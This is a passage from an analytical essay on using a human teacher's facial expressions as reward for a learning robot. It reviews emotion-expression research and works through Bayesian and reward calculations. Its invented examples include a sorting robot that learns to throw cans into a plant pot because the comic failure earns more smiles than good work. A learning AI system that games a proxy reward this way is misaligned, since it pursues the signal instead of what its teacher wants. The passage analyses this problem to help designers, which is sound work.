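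Surprise is easier to study, because an experimenter can control what people expect. In one experiment that Tcherkassof and Dupré describe, participants opened the laboratory door to leave and found a room with green walls and a red chair where the corridor should have been. Only 5% showed the full expression of surprise, with wide eyes, raised eyebrows and an open mouth. Another 17% widened their eyes and raised their eyebrows. In a related series of experiments, most participants said they had been surprised, and most believed their faces had shown it strongly.

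These people were wrong about their own facial expressions, which is a reason not to rely on teachers' memories of when they smiled. They could still have been right about being surprised. Reisenzein and colleagues conclude that neither weak emotions nor people holding back their expressions can explain why the expressions were missing.

Holding back expressions may matter more outside the laboratory. At an airport baggage office, passengers who had lost their luggage reported anger or sadness but showed very few negative expressions. They were talking to the person who might find their bags, so some may have been trying to stay polite. A teacher could do the same when a robot fails in front of its builder.

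### What actors do with their faces

A person who does not make the expected expression may make a different one. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) studied 604 photographs from two books by Howard Schatz, who had given professional actors detailed scenarios to portray. In one scenario, a biker comes out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. Without seeing the photographs, 839 people rated the scenarios for 13 emotions, and three experts coded the action units in each face. The researchers considered using software for the coding, but their experts found that it made systematic mistakes.

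The researchers then compared each face with the configuration that basic emotion theory predicts for the scenario's main emotion. Their match score is twice the number of action units the two share, divided by the sum of the number in each. It ranges from 0 (no shared action units) to 1 (identical sets). Suppose the predicted happy face consists of raised cheeks (AU6) and raised lip corners (AU12), and an actor shows both plus parted lips (AU25) and a dropped jaw (AU26). The score is then 2 × 2/(2 + 4), or .67.

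The median score was .50 for happiness and .44 for both fear and surprise. Awe scored .63, but only two photographs fell into that category. The other nine emotions scored below .40. The actors did not match the predicted faces more closely when the scenarios were more intense. They scowled in only about 30% of the anger scenarios, and about half of their scowls occurred in scenarios that were not about anger. A scowl was still evidence of an anger scenario, because only 128 of the 604 scenarios (21%) were about anger.

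Le Mau and colleagues also tested how much the scenario influences observers. Some people rated each face alone, and others rated it together with its scenario. Ratings of the face and scenario together had a median correlation of .84 with ratings of the scenario alone and .66 with ratings of the face alone. Observers used both, but relied more on the scenario. A robot also has some of this context, such as whether it has just dropped a jar, but software that analyzes only the teacher's face doesn't use it.

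The actors were still posing, and nobody measured what they felt. They may also have chosen unusual expressions because these make better pictures for a book. Their portrayals are therefore better evidence against the standard posed photographs than about how people look when they have real feelings. An actor who knows why a character is angry does not just make a stereotypical angry face, so the uniform expressions in older studies may be largely due to the short, generic instructions used in those studies.

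### Reactions to 2,185 videos

Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, recorded spontaneous reactions on a much larger scale, with 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos, which included births, funerals, accidents and practical jokes. The English-language survey had 1,332 participants, mostly from North America and Europe, and the Japanese one had 61. Most participants chose from 34 emotions to describe their response to each video, and rated the intensity of each chosen emotion from 1 to 100.

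Human raters and a neural network then labelled the emotions they detected in each recording. A statistical model used these labels to predict how people would report feeling about videos not used in its training. English and Japanese speakers' reports shared 21 distinct dimensions of emotion, and faces predicted at least 12 of them. The model could not separate joy from relief, or sadness from anger. Confusing joy with relief might do a robot little harm, since a teacher could feel either when a can lands safely in the bin.

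The model predicted feelings more accurately when it used more faces. With a single recording, its predictions of the average feeling about a video had a correlation of only .26 in the United States and .14 in Japan, where expressions were also less intense. When Cowen and colleagues averaged the expressions of many viewers, the correlations rose to .70 and .80.

Averaging helps because people's individual differences partly cancel out. One American's recording captured 14.5% of the relevant variation in the average American expression. If one recording captures a share *s*, the average of *N* people's recordings captures *Ns*/(*Ns* + 1 − *s*). Ten Americans would capture about 63%, and fifty about 89%. One Japanese recording captured 3.1%, so even fifty would capture only about 62%.

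A robot with one teacher cannot average across people to cancel out that teacher's habits. But Cowen and colleagues got the .26 figure by comparing each person's face with other people's reports, so it does not measure how well a face reveals its owner's feelings. When they compared faces with their owners' reports, about 70% of the variation that faces could explain was unique to the individual, so a person's face contained information about their own reaction that strangers' faces did not. The researchers could not tell how accurate such individual predictions might become, because they did not know how consistently people reported their feelings.

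The recorded expressions were not entirely spontaneous. Some people in the pilot studies said they had held back their reactions, so the researchers added the instruction "Use your face expressively." Participants may have acted out what they thought they should feel, which would make their faces easier to read. The same may be true of the museum visitors who knew their expressions would help train the agent.

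### People and software judging the same faces

Tcherkassof and Dupré tested whether people or software could identify feelings from spontaneous facial expressions. They used 232 videos of people who did tasks designed to produce emotions and reported what they felt. A total of 1,383 observers judged the videos, as did Affdex, a program that classifies facial expressions. The expressions were only weakly consistent with the reported feelings, and both the observers and Affdex identified those feelings poorly.

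Tcherkassof and Dupré favour the view that observers construct the emotions they see in a face. But the faces may also have contained too little information for anyone to judge them well, or some of the reports may have been wrong. Poor human performance does not prove that the information was missing, since a program might find a pattern that people overlook.

A robot designer who has observers label teachers' faces as pleased or displeased will train the robot to reproduce the observers' opinions. Those opinions can be useful, as Cowen and colleagues showed by predicting average feelings from them. But the designer would have to check them against something else, such as the teachers' own reports. Cui and colleagues avoided observers' labels by training their reaction mapping on the reward the robot had earned.

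### Smiling and other pleasant feelings

A teacher's pleasant feelings might include relief that the robot did not drop a jar, or interest in how it grips a can. *More than just smiling* (Manokara, Teulings and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such feelings look different from one another. The study recorded 163 Dutch speakers, each alone in a room, describing times when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. The participants then picked the two to five seconds in which they thought they had expressed each emotion most intensely.

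This produced 3,541 clips, which software checked for 25 movements of the face and head. One of the researchers, a certified coder, spent about 200 hours coding 264 of the clips by hand. The software agreed with the coder well enough on only 10 of the movements, so the team dropped the other 15, including lowered eyebrows, the main part of a frown.

Smiling was distinctive of eight of the 22 emotions, including amusement, triumph and tenderness. Nine had other distinctive movements, such as a raised chin for determination and raised eyebrows for hope. None of the 10 movements was distinctive of the remaining five, which included admiration and awe.

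People do smile when they feel hopeful or relieved, even though smiling is not distinctive of those emotions. Manokara and colleagues counted a movement as distinctive of an emotion if it appeared more often for that emotion than across the whole set. People smiled in 89% of the amusement clips, which was 21% more often than in general, so they must have smiled in about 74% of all the clips. For the 14 emotions without a distinctive smile, the published figures imply an average of roughly 69%.

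These rates are probably much higher than those a robot would encounter. The participants were telling stories and had picked their most expressive moments. A movement also counted if it appeared at any point in the clip. The software recorded closed eyes in 80% of the clips about positive surprise, and a lot of that was probably ordinary blinking.

The differences between emotions were also small, as Manokara and colleagues acknowledge. People raised their outer eyebrows in 42% of the clips about relief, only 9% more often than in general, so a robot that saw a teacher raise their eyebrows once could learn little about which pleasant feeling the teacher had. The researchers expect larger differences between positive and negative emotions. But they recorded no unpleasant or neutral memories, so their clips cannot show how often people smile when displeased.

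## The probability that a smile means approval

A robot learning from a teacher's face has to infer approval from a smile. It needs the probability that a smiling teacher approves, which can be very different from the probability that an approving teacher smiles. For example, a teacher who smiles at every can, whether it lands in the bin or misses, smiles 100% of the time when they approve, but their smile doesn't help the robot tell whether they approve. The two probabilities are easy to confuse. One figure in the review by Barrett and colleagues describes the chance that a scowling person is angry as the chance that an angry person is scowling.

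### Four criteria for reading a face

Barrett and colleagues argue that a facial configuration has to meet four criteria before anyone can treat it as the expression of an emotion. Applied to smiles and happiness, they are:

- Reliability: people smile when they are happy.
- Specificity: people rarely smile when they are not happy.
- Generalizability: both patterns hold across studies, situations and populations.
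- Validity: independent evidence shows that the smiling people really were happy.

The review classifies reliability and specificity rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. The 13% average for complete expressions in Durán and Fernández-Dols's meta-analysis is below the weak range.

Specificity is harder to judge because most studies of facial movement do not report false positives, cases where the expression appears without the emotion. Barrett and colleagues list specificity as "unknown" for healthy adults in every kind of study they reviewed, whether the expressions were spontaneous or posed. For infants and people born blind, they found that the evidence did not support specificity. A designer can therefore look up roughly how often people smile when they are happy, but usually not how often they smile when they aren't.

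The evidence for generalizability also has gaps. The 2019 review found no study that had measured spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in a small, remote society.

Validity is difficult to establish because no physical measurement identifies an emotion. In anger, for example, blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same. Assumptions about what a situation makes people feel can also be wrong. In one experiment, researchers gave babies a cookie, took it away and left it in sight but out of reach. The babies scowled, and the researchers concluded that seven-month-olds could express anger. Members of the same team later decided that these movements were signs of general distress. A robot designer may find validity easier to check, because an adult teacher can say whether the robot was right to bin the can. However, some teachers will be too polite to criticise the robot.

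Barrett and colleagues require strong results on all four criteria, which is reasonable for deciding whether a smile is *the* expression of happiness. A robot can use a looser standard, because it mainly needs to know how often the teacher smiles at good actions compared with bad ones. If a teacher smiled at only 20% of the actions they approved of, and never at anything else, the smile's reliability would be weak but every smile would mean approval. A smile that followed 80% of good actions and 80% of bad ones would have strong reliability but would not help the robot distinguish between them.

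### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, turns the probability of a smile given approval into the probability of approval given a smile:

P(approval | smile) = P(smile | approval) × P(approval) / P(smile)

The vertical bar means "given". P(approval) is the prior probability, which is how likely approval was before the robot looked at the teacher's face. P(smile) is how often the teacher smiles for any reason.

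Here is an example with invented figures. After each action, the sorting robot's teacher approves, disapproves or makes no evaluation, perhaps because they are not watching.

| Teacher's evaluation | Prior probability | Probability of a smile | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | .30 | .40 | .12 |
| Disapproval | .20 | .20 | .04 |
| No evaluation | .50 | .10 | .05 |

The products add up to .21, so the teacher smiles after 21% of actions. Approval accounts for .12 of that, and .12/.21 is about .57. A smile therefore raises the probability of approval from 30% to about 57%, and a robot that took every smile as approval would be wrong about 43% of smiles.

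The probability that a smile means approval depends heavily on the prior probabilities of approval and disapproval. If the teacher approves of 10% of a beginner robot's actions and disapproves of 40%, a smile means approval only 24% of the time. If the robot is skilled and the figures are 60% and 10%, a smile means approval 83% of the time. Smiles are therefore least reliable early in training, when the robot most needs feedback.

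The smile probabilities may also change during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2017 finding that people judge an action against what the learner can currently do. A teacher can therefore praise an action at first and later stop praising it.

Software errors weaken the inference further. *Automated detection of smiles as discrete episodes* reports a test on 30 young adults in which software recognised 82.9% of the video frames that showed a smile and correctly ignored 89.7% of those that did not. The participants also did other things that might confuse the software, and it mistook 11.3% of these for smiles, most often when people covered their mouths or yawned. If the robot judged each reaction from one frame, with the same frame-by-frame error rates, a detected smile in the example above would mean approval 46% of the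 time instead of 57%. Because the teacher is not smiling after most actions, even a low rate of false alarms would account for nearly a third of the detected smiles.

### How much one smile is worth

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a cue is under one state than under another. It measures the strength of the cue separately from the prior probabilities. In the example, a smile has a probability of .40 under approval and .20 under disapproval, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The robot multiplies this ratio by the prior odds. If approval and disapproval were equally likely before the smile, the odds of approval rise from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%.

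Unusually, Le Mau and colleagues counted false positives, so their data allow a rough estimate of a likelihood ratio. The starting odds that a scenario was about anger were 128 to 476, and the odds after a scowl were about 1 to 1, so a scowl multiplied the odds of anger by about 3.7. If only one scenario in 20 had been about anger, the probability of anger after a scowl would have been about 16% with the same likelihood ratio.

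That calculation also shows that published specificity figures need careful reading. The researchers report a specificity of .52 for anger, but this is the share of scowls that came from anger scenarios, which depends on how many anger scenarios the books contained. Specificity usually means the share of non-anger scenarios in which the actors did not scowl. Since the actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenarios, that share must be roughly 92%.

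### Why five smiles may be worth less than one

Several weak cues can add up to strong evidence. Suppose the robot repeats an action, the teacher's opinion of it stays the same, and approval and disapproval start out equally likely. If each smile doubles the odds of approval, four smiles raise them to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. A fifth raises them to 32 to 1, or 97%, so it takes five smiles for the probability to exceed 95%.

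This calculation leaves out the times when the teacher did not smile. In the example, an approving teacher does not smile 60% of the time and a disapproving one 80% of the time, so each attempt without a smile multiplies the odds of approval by 0.75. Five smiles in ten attempts give odds of about 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88%.

It also assumes that the smiles are independent, meaning that, for a given evaluation, one smile does not make the next more likely. One teacher's smiles are rarely independent, because the teacher may be in a good mood all afternoon or chatting with a friend. A single smile can also be counted as many, since two seconds of smiling fills 60 images at 30 images per second.

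Differences between teachers cause the same problem. If one teacher in ten grins at everything, and the others smile at a third of the actions they approve of and a ninth of those they disapprove of, the average rates are still .40 and .20. The first smile from an unfamiliar teacher therefore still doubles the odds of approval. But five smiles in a row almost certainly come from a teacher who grins at everything, so the probability of approval is then about 51%, lower than after a single smile.

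When Manokara and colleagues tested which movements went with which positive emotions, they adjusted their statistics for differences between participants and for similarities among one person's clips. A robot could make a similar adjustment by learning how often its teacher smiles when nothing has happened.

### Fixed rewards for smiles and frowns

A simpler design skips these probabilities and gives each expression a fixed value, such as +1 for a smile, −1 for a frown and 0 for anything else. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes a 2011 method that treated deliberate feedback this way, giving the agent a reward of +0.5 when the trainer's feedback was positive and −0.5 when it was negative. The agent learned useful policies from consistent feedback and worse ones from inconsistent feedback.

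With smiles and frowns, the average reward for a behaviour is easy to work out. The robot earns +1 whenever the teacher smiles and −1 whenever the teacher frowns, so over many attempts:

expected reward = P(smile | behaviour) − P(frown | behaviour)

The teacher's evaluation affects the reward only by changing how often the teacher smiles or frowns, because this formula has no term for the evaluation itself. Anything else that changes those rates affects the reward in the same way.

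Now suppose the robot can do three things with a can. It can bin it properly, put it down in the wrong place, or fling it over its shoulder into a plant pot. The teacher approves only of the first, but finds the third very funny. These figures are also invented:

| Behaviour | P(smile) | P(frown) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | .30 | .05 | .25 |
| Dull error | .20 | .25 | −.05 |
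| Comic failure | .60 | .15 | .45 |

The comic failure earns the most reward, so a robot that maximises its reward will learn to throw cans at the plant. The teacher never approves of the throw and frowns at it three times as often as at good work, but they also smile at it twice as often, and the smiles outweigh the frowns. This happens even though the camera and learning algorithm work correctly and the teacher is consistent.

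More data makes the mistake more likely. If the robot tries good work and comic failure 25 times each and the reactions are independent, the comic failure will have the higher average about 86% of the time. With 100 tries of each, this rises to about 99%.

A robot that applied Bayes' rule with the same smile probabilities for every behaviour would still treat a smile at the flying can as evidence of approval, when it is evidence that the throw was funny. To avoid this mistake, the robot would need an estimate of how often teachers smile at comic failures they disapprove of.

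### Noise and bias

Some errors are unrelated to what the robot did. Suppose a faulty camera replaces half the readings with a random smile or frown. The expected rewards shrink by half, to .125 for good work, −.025 for the dull error and .225 for the comic failure, but their order stays the same, so the robot just needs more tries to learn it. To rank good work above the dull error with about 98% probability, it needs roughly 33 tries of each with a working camera and 246 with the faulty one.

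A teacher who smiles more at everything does similarly little harm. If they smile an extra 10% of the time after every behaviour, and frown no less, each expected reward goes up by .10 and the ranking of behaviours does not change. This holds as long as every behaviour takes the same number of steps, because otherwise the robot can collect more extra smiles by taking more steps.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) examines how much noise language models can tolerate when they learn from pass-or-fail marks, some of which are wrong. In its analysis, the outcome depends on the share of correct answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. If this difference is positive, the model should eventually become as accurate as it would with perfect marking, but more slowly. If it is zero, the model does not systematically improve, and if it is negative, the model gets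 worse. When the researchers trained a model on Python programming tasks with deliberately corrupted marks, its accuracy switched from rising to falling at about the predicted point.

Well above that point, even heavy noise may do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model's best score on programming tests fell only from .892 to .869 when the verifier wrongly failed 30% of correct answers and wrongly passed 30% of incorrect ones, instead of 5% of each.

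Feedback that is wrong more often than right can still be useful if the learner knows it is usually wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) tested this with simulated trainers and a small version of Pac-Man. A trainer who was always wrong helped as much as one who was always right, once the agent had learned to reverse the feedback. But performance suffered severely when the agent wrongly assumed that every trainer was right 80% of the time.

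Reversing the feedback would not help the sorting robot. If its designer swapped the signs, good work would score −.25, the comic failure −.45 and the dull error +.05, so the robot would learn the dull error of putting cans down in the wrong place. With the original signs, good work correctly scores above the dull error but wrongly scores below the comic failure, so no single correction for the teacher's overall accuracy can make both comparisons right.

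An average over all failures can hide this bias. Suppose that a smile counts as a pass and anything else as a fail, and that 30% of the robot's good work passes, along with 60% of its comic failures and 20% of its dull ones. If a fifth of its failures are comic, 28% of all failures pass. Good work passes slightly more often, so by Rad and colleagues' rule the robot should slowly improve. Their rule uses a single pass rate for all wrong answers, although it allows that rate to change over time. Here the rate rises as the robot learns to prefer comic failures. Once more than a quarter of its failures are comic, failures pass more often than good work, and the robot starts to get worse. A designer who checked the smiles only before training would have concluded that they were safe to use.

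## Pleasant and unpleasant feeling, and what it is about

A robot that learns from reward doesn't need to tell anger from disgust. If the teacher feels either one when a jar goes into the recycling bin, the reward should be negative. Faces do show valence, meaning whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, to some extent, so the weak results for separate emotions matter somewhat less. But a robot that reads valence correctly can still be wrong about what the teacher is pleased or displeased with.

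### Electrodes on the cheek and brow

Much of the evidence on valence comes from facial electromyography (EMG), which measures the electrical activity of muscles through electrodes on the skin. Researchers mostly record two muscles. The *zygomaticus major* in the cheek pulls up the lip corners (AU12), and the *corrugator supercilii* above the eyebrow pulls the brows down and together (AU4). As *Unobservable Facial Actions and Emotion* explains, EMG also detects activity too slight to see, so it can pick up reactions a camera would miss. Researchers often subtract a muscle's activity in the second before an event from its activity afterward, so that constant brow tension isn't mistaken for a reaction to the event.

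In *Looking at pictures* (1993), Peter Lang and his colleagues reported the classic finding that activity in people's cheek and brow muscles varied with how pleasant they found colour photographs, which they viewed for six seconds each. Larsen and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of positive and negative affect on electromyographic activity over zygomaticus major*, compared the two muscles while 68 women reacted to pictures, sounds and words. The brow more closely followed how pleasant or unpleasant things felt, tensing for unpleasant ones and relaxing for pleasant ones, whereas the cheek showed no such simple relation.

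In *Facial EMG sensing for monitoring affect using a wearable device*, cheek activity was higher for both pleasant and unpleasant videos than for neutral ones, perhaps because people grimace as well as smile. This is a problem for robot designers because the simplest designs rely on smiles, and software can have trouble coding lowered brows, as it did for Manokara and colleagues.

The relation is also weak for single reactions. In *Relationships among Facial Mimicry, Emotional Experience, and Emotion Recognition*, people's feelings while they watched moving facial expressions had a correlation of −.26 with brow activity and .28 with cheek activity. *Action-value processing underlies the role of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* reports a far weaker relation for pictures. Brow activity explained only 0.07% of the variation in the pictures' pleasantness ratings, and cheek activity had no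 detectable relation to them. These were standard ratings, not the viewers' own, so some viewers may have disagreed with them.

### Software that estimates valence from video

A household robot would have to use a camera, because few teachers will wear electrodes. Shepelenko, Kosonogov and Shestakova (2026), in *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships*, tested the commercial program FaceReader on 88 people. Each person saw 32 pictures of dogs, some ill or injured, and decided how much money to give each dog. FaceReader scored the valence of their facial expressions, and the participants later saw the pictures again and rated their feelings.

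The software's scores had a correlation of .46 with the ratings in one group and .87 in the other. The groups gave nearly the same ratings, so the difference was in how well the software measured their faces. People in the first group wore EMG electrodes, which, together with the tape holding them on, covered 10 to 12 square centimetres of the brow and cheek. The tape is the most likely explanation, but a few people in that group also had glasses or short beards, and the software sampled their faces half as often.

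Even with uncovered faces, the correlation fell from .87 to .71 when the researchers did not subtract each person's expression in the second before the picture appeared. A robot could make the same correction by comparing the teacher's face just before and just after each action.

Shepelenko and colleagues calculated the correlation of .87 after averaging FaceReader's scores and the viewers' ratings across the group for each picture. It therefore doesn't show how well FaceReader can tell one person's feeling about one picture. If differences between viewers were the only thing keeping the correlation below 1, the averaging formula used earlier for webcam recordings would give a correlation of only about .25 between one person's face and the average feeling about a picture. That figure would be higher if something else had also lowered the group correlation, but .87 is still too high an estimate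 for a robot with one teacher.

### Tennis players between points

For *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions in competitive tennis matches*, Fritsch, Fiedler and colleagues (2024) filmed 20 tennis players in competitive matches and showed them up to 40 of their own rallies, usually the next day. For each rally they remembered, the players rated how good or bad they had felt just afterwards and how strongly their behaviour showed it. Within players, the correlation between feeling and expression was .58 for positive feelings after won points and .64 for negative feelings after lost ones.

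These correlations are high, but each player supplied both ratings while watching the same video. A player who saw himself clench his fist may have concluded that he had been delighted. The players also rated their whole behaviour, including gestures, posture and shouts, so the correlations don't show how much their faces revealed.

For a more independent test, two sports students judged whether each player had shown an expression. After won points, each extra point of positive feeling on the players' seven-point scale multiplied the odds that the students saw a positive expression by 1.90 to 1.95, compared with 2.11 when the players judged themselves. After lost points, each extra point of negative feeling multiplied the odds that they saw a negative expression by 1.68, compared with 2.35 when the players judged themselves.

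In the model behind these figures, both students were more likely to see a positive expression when the player's good feeling was stronger. The chance was 24% when a typical player felt as good as they usually did after winning a point, 55% when the feeling was two scale points stronger, and 8% when it was two scale points weaker. A teacher's satisfaction at the twentieth can is probably closer to the weak end of this range.

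The students knew who had won each point, so the study didn't test whether an observer can tell good feelings from bad ones by behaviour alone. Guessing "positive" after every won point and "negative" after every lost one would have matched the players' reported feelings in 88% of rallies. Knowing the outcome can't explain why stronger feelings were easier to see, because Fritsch and colleagues analysed won and lost points separately.

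The players said they had shown nothing in 121 of the 294 cases where they felt good after winning a point (41%), and in 77 of the 318 cases where they felt bad after losing one (24%). If teachers are similar, a robot will miss more approval than disapproval. It should not treat a blank face as a sign of a neutral opinion.

### Which facial movements show valence

FaceReader estimates valence indirectly, by scoring the face for happiness and several negative emotions, then subtracting the strongest negative score from the happiness score. A face that scores .7 for happiness, .2 for anger and .1 for sadness gets a valence of .5. The designer gets a single number, but it still depends on how well the program recognises emotion categories.

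In *An Artificial Intelligence Model for Sensing Affective Valence and Arousal from Facial Images*, Nomiya, Shimokawa and colleagues (2025) instead trained a neural network to estimate valence directly from 17 action units. It learned from 48 people who made faces to express different feelings. The researchers tested it on 23 others, who watched films and later rated how they had felt second by second. The network's estimates were about as accurate as FaceReader's, but the researchers did not consider that accuracy satisfactory.

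The researchers tested which movements mattered by removing one action unit at a time and measuring how much the error grew. On deliberately made faces, the most useful movements included lowered brows, raised inner brows and raised lip corners. On the faces of people watching films, the brows and eyelids mattered most, and the smile was no longer among the most useful movements. This may be because people smile more when asked to express a pleasant feeling than when they simply have one. The researchers suggest two other reasons: Japanese people, who made up both samples, may express more with their eyes than their mouths, and the coding software sometimes missed mouth movements.

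The smile was a better indicator of feeling in *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context* (Namba, Kabir and colleagues, 2017). The researchers secretly filmed 29 students as each watched film clips alone, then asked permission to use the recordings. When a student's lip corners went up, their ratings of amusement and contentment were about two points higher on a nine-point scale, and their ratings of pain and disgust were about two points lower. The sample was small. The clips were also chosen to produce very different feelings, such as amusement and disgust, so the smile might be less useful for telling a good can from a slightly better one.

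### Reactions to wins and losses

Seeing a robot succeed or fail is more like seeing the result of a bet than a photograph of a dog, so gambling experiments may be a closer comparison. They can also test appraisal theories, because the experimenter controls whether an event helps or obstructs the player's goals. *Appraisals Generate Specific Configurations of Facial Muscle Movements in a Gambling Task* (Gentsch, Grandjean and Scherer, 2015) found that about 0.6 seconds after players saw the result, their facial muscles began to respond to whether they had won, lost or broken even. About 0.2 seconds later, the muscles began to respond to how much power the players had in the situation. The players' faces therefore carried information about their judgements, although the researchers needed sensitive electrodes to detect it.

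Other experiments differ on which muscle responds. In *Disappointment and regret enhance corrugator reactivity in a gambling task* (Wu and Clark, 2014), 51 people chose between wheels of fortune that could win or lose them up to £2.10 a time. Losses tensed the brow, but wins had no detectable effect on the cheek. The same people's cheeks did respond to pleasant pictures, so the electrodes were working. In *Near-wins and near-losses in gambling*, both wins and losses raised cheek activity, but only losses raised brow activity. In *Escalating frustration*, a replication of an earlier experiment, neither muscle's activity distinguished wins from blocked wins.

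The small size of the response is also a problem for cameras. Wu and Clark's figures imply that average brow activity differed by only about 4% of its resting level between the largest win and the largest loss.

People may smile more at a win when they have company. In *Behind the Robot's Smiles and Frowns*, an android showed players the result of a game through its facial expressions, and the players smiled more when they had won and frowned more when they had lost. If company does increase smiling, that would fit Fridlund's view that smiles are for an audience. It would also help robot designers, since a teacher who treats the robot as company may react to it more visibly than a gambler reacts to a wheel.

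### The object of a feeling

Even if the software reads valence perfectly, the robot still has to work out what the feeling is about. In the study of dog pictures, for example, people looked unhappiest when they saw the dogs to which they gave the most money. Among those with uncovered faces, the correlation between FaceReader's valence score and donations was −.83.

If an agent picked a dog to help, showed the person its picture and treated a pleasant expression as approval of the choice, it would learn to pick healthy dogs, even though people wanted to help the sick ones. It would correctly detect that the sick dogs upset people but misinterpret their distress as disapproval of its choice.

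The sorting robot could make the same mistake. A teacher might wince on realising that they had put a jar among the cans, smile at something the experimenter said, or remember an unpaid bill just as the gripper closes. Feelings can also be about things that have not happened yet. In *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption of social and nonsocial rewards*, people's brows relaxed more when they anticipated a reward they wanted more. A teacher who sees the robot reach for the right can may therefore look pleased before the robot has done anything with it, and the robot may attribute the expression to the wrong action.

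The effect of thoughts about unpaid bills on the teacher's expressions averages out over many attempts, but reactions to the teacher's own mistakes may not, because those mistakes can coincide with particular actions. If the robot handles jars only when the teacher has put one on the table by accident, the teacher may wince every time, even when the robot correctly sets the jar aside. The robot would then learn that setting jars aside is bad.

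Subtracting the expression the teacher had just before the robot's action helps with feelings the teacher already had, such as misery from a headache. It does not help when the teacher has a new thought just as the robot acts, and it does not remove the teacher's reaction to the robot itself. *Is It Me or the Robot?* found that people's valence during a mental task depended on whether a robot was present and how it interacted with them. A teacher who finds the robot charming may smile whenever it turns to face them, regardless of what it has just done.

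Even when a feeling is about the right thing, it may not match the person's evaluation. Nascimben and Ramsøy (2020), in *A Minimal Setup for Spontaneous Smile Quantification Applicable for Valence Detection*, asked people to rate music videos for emotional tone and, separately, for how much they liked them. Cheek activity was more closely related to emotional tone than to any other rating. People can love a sad song without smiling at it, and a teacher can fully approve of how a robot clears up broken glass without finding it pleasant to watch.

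The teacher must also care about the result. In two experiments reported in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, people's own winnings explained 16% and 20% of the variation in their happiness from moment to moment, while a partner's winnings explained only 5% and 6%. Teachers with no stake of their own may judge the robot's work accurately but feel very little about it, so these results support Cui and colleagues' decision to tie their teachers' pay to the robot's score.

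### Better than expected

People's feelings also depend on what they expected. A prediction error is the result minus the expected result, so it is positive when things go better than expected. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* describes gambling experiments by Robb Rutledge and colleagues in which people's happiness rose after positive prediction errors and fell after negative ones.

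Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, went further by varying the size of a reward independently of its probability. People's happiness depended on how a result compared with its expected probability, but not on the reward's size. Size did affect their choices, so their choices revealed something about what they valued that their happiness did not.

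*Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* gives an equation for happiness in such tasks. Leaving out the person's usual mood and the fading effects of earlier events, it is:

feeling = *a* × expected result + *b* × (actual result − expected result)

If *a* and *b* are equal, the expected result cancels out, so the feeling depends only on what happened. If *b* is larger, a lower expectation makes the same result feel better.

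Suppose that *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.6, and that the teacher scores the robot's work from 0 to 10. The robot usually places a can carefully in the bin, which the teacher scores 8 and has come to expect. One day it drops the can from too high. The teacher expects a miss, worth 2, but the can bounces off the rim and falls in, which earns a 5.

| Behaviour | Actual score | Expected score | Prediction error | Feeling |
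|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful placement | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Clumsy drop, first time | 5 | 2 | +3 | 2.2 |
| Clumsy drop, once the teacher expects it | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 |

The teacher judges the careful placement to be better but feels better about the first clumsy drop. If their face shows that feeling accurately, a robot that uses their expression as reward will learn the drop instead of the placement.

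In this example, the robot would learn the wrong method if it tried each only once, but repeating them would correct the mistake. If the teacher's expectation moves halfway towards the latest score each time, the second drop feels as good as the careful placement, at 1.6, and the third feels worse, at 1.3. But if feelings depended only on prediction errors, so that *a* was 0, both methods would eventually produce a feeling of 0, and the teacher's face would no longer show which was better. Expectations may also take a long time to settle during training, because the robot's skill keeps changing.

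All of this assumes that facial expressions follow prediction errors as reported happiness does, and the evidence for that is mixed. Wu and Clark found that the probability of a result had no detectable effect on players' facial muscles, so an unlikely loss did not measurably tense the brow more than a likely one.

The brow did respond to a different comparison. After each result, players saw what the other wheel would have paid, and their brows tensed more when they had missed a better result. The missed amount affected players' ratings of how pleased they were less than half as much as the amount they got. The two amounts affected brow tension about equally, although those estimates were imprecise. A teacher who has just watched another robot do the job better might therefore frown at work they consider acceptable.

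Surprise may also affect the brow directly. Topolinski and Strack (2015), in *Corrugator activity confirms immediate negative affect in surprise*, showed 28 people emotionally neutral trivia, and the more surprising facts produced more brow activity. When the can unexpectedly bounces in, the teacher might therefore frown briefly before smiling, and a robot that used only the first moment would mistake a positive reaction for a negative one. A designer could reduce these effects by letting the teacher watch each behaviour several times before the robot starts learning from their face.

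## Smiles without approval and frowns without disapproval

Few studies report how often people smile when they are not pleased, but some researchers have filmed frustrated, embarrassed or disappointed people, and many of them smiled.

### Smiling at a broken web form

Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012), in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, asked 27 graduate students to try out a web form designed to be as annoying as possible. The form rejected one entry after another while a large timer ran on the screen. The students also saw a false message that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished in under two minutes. At the end, they had to type out distorted letters that were almost impossible to read, then explain to the camera why they had been slower than most people. Close to 90% of them smiled when frustrated, even though they reported strong frustration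 afterwards.

In a separate experiment, 15 employees of a large company described a past frustrating experience, and the researchers encouraged them to show frustration on their faces. Close to 90% of them did not smile. A designer who collected acted examples of frustration would therefore get nearly the opposite of what the frustrated students did. When Hoque and colleagues trained software to tell frustration, delight and neutral expressions apart from faces and voices, it was right about 82% of the time on acted clips and 42% on real ones, compared with about a third for guessing.

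Almost all the students also smiled when they were delighted, so the likelihood ratio of a smile must have been close to 1.

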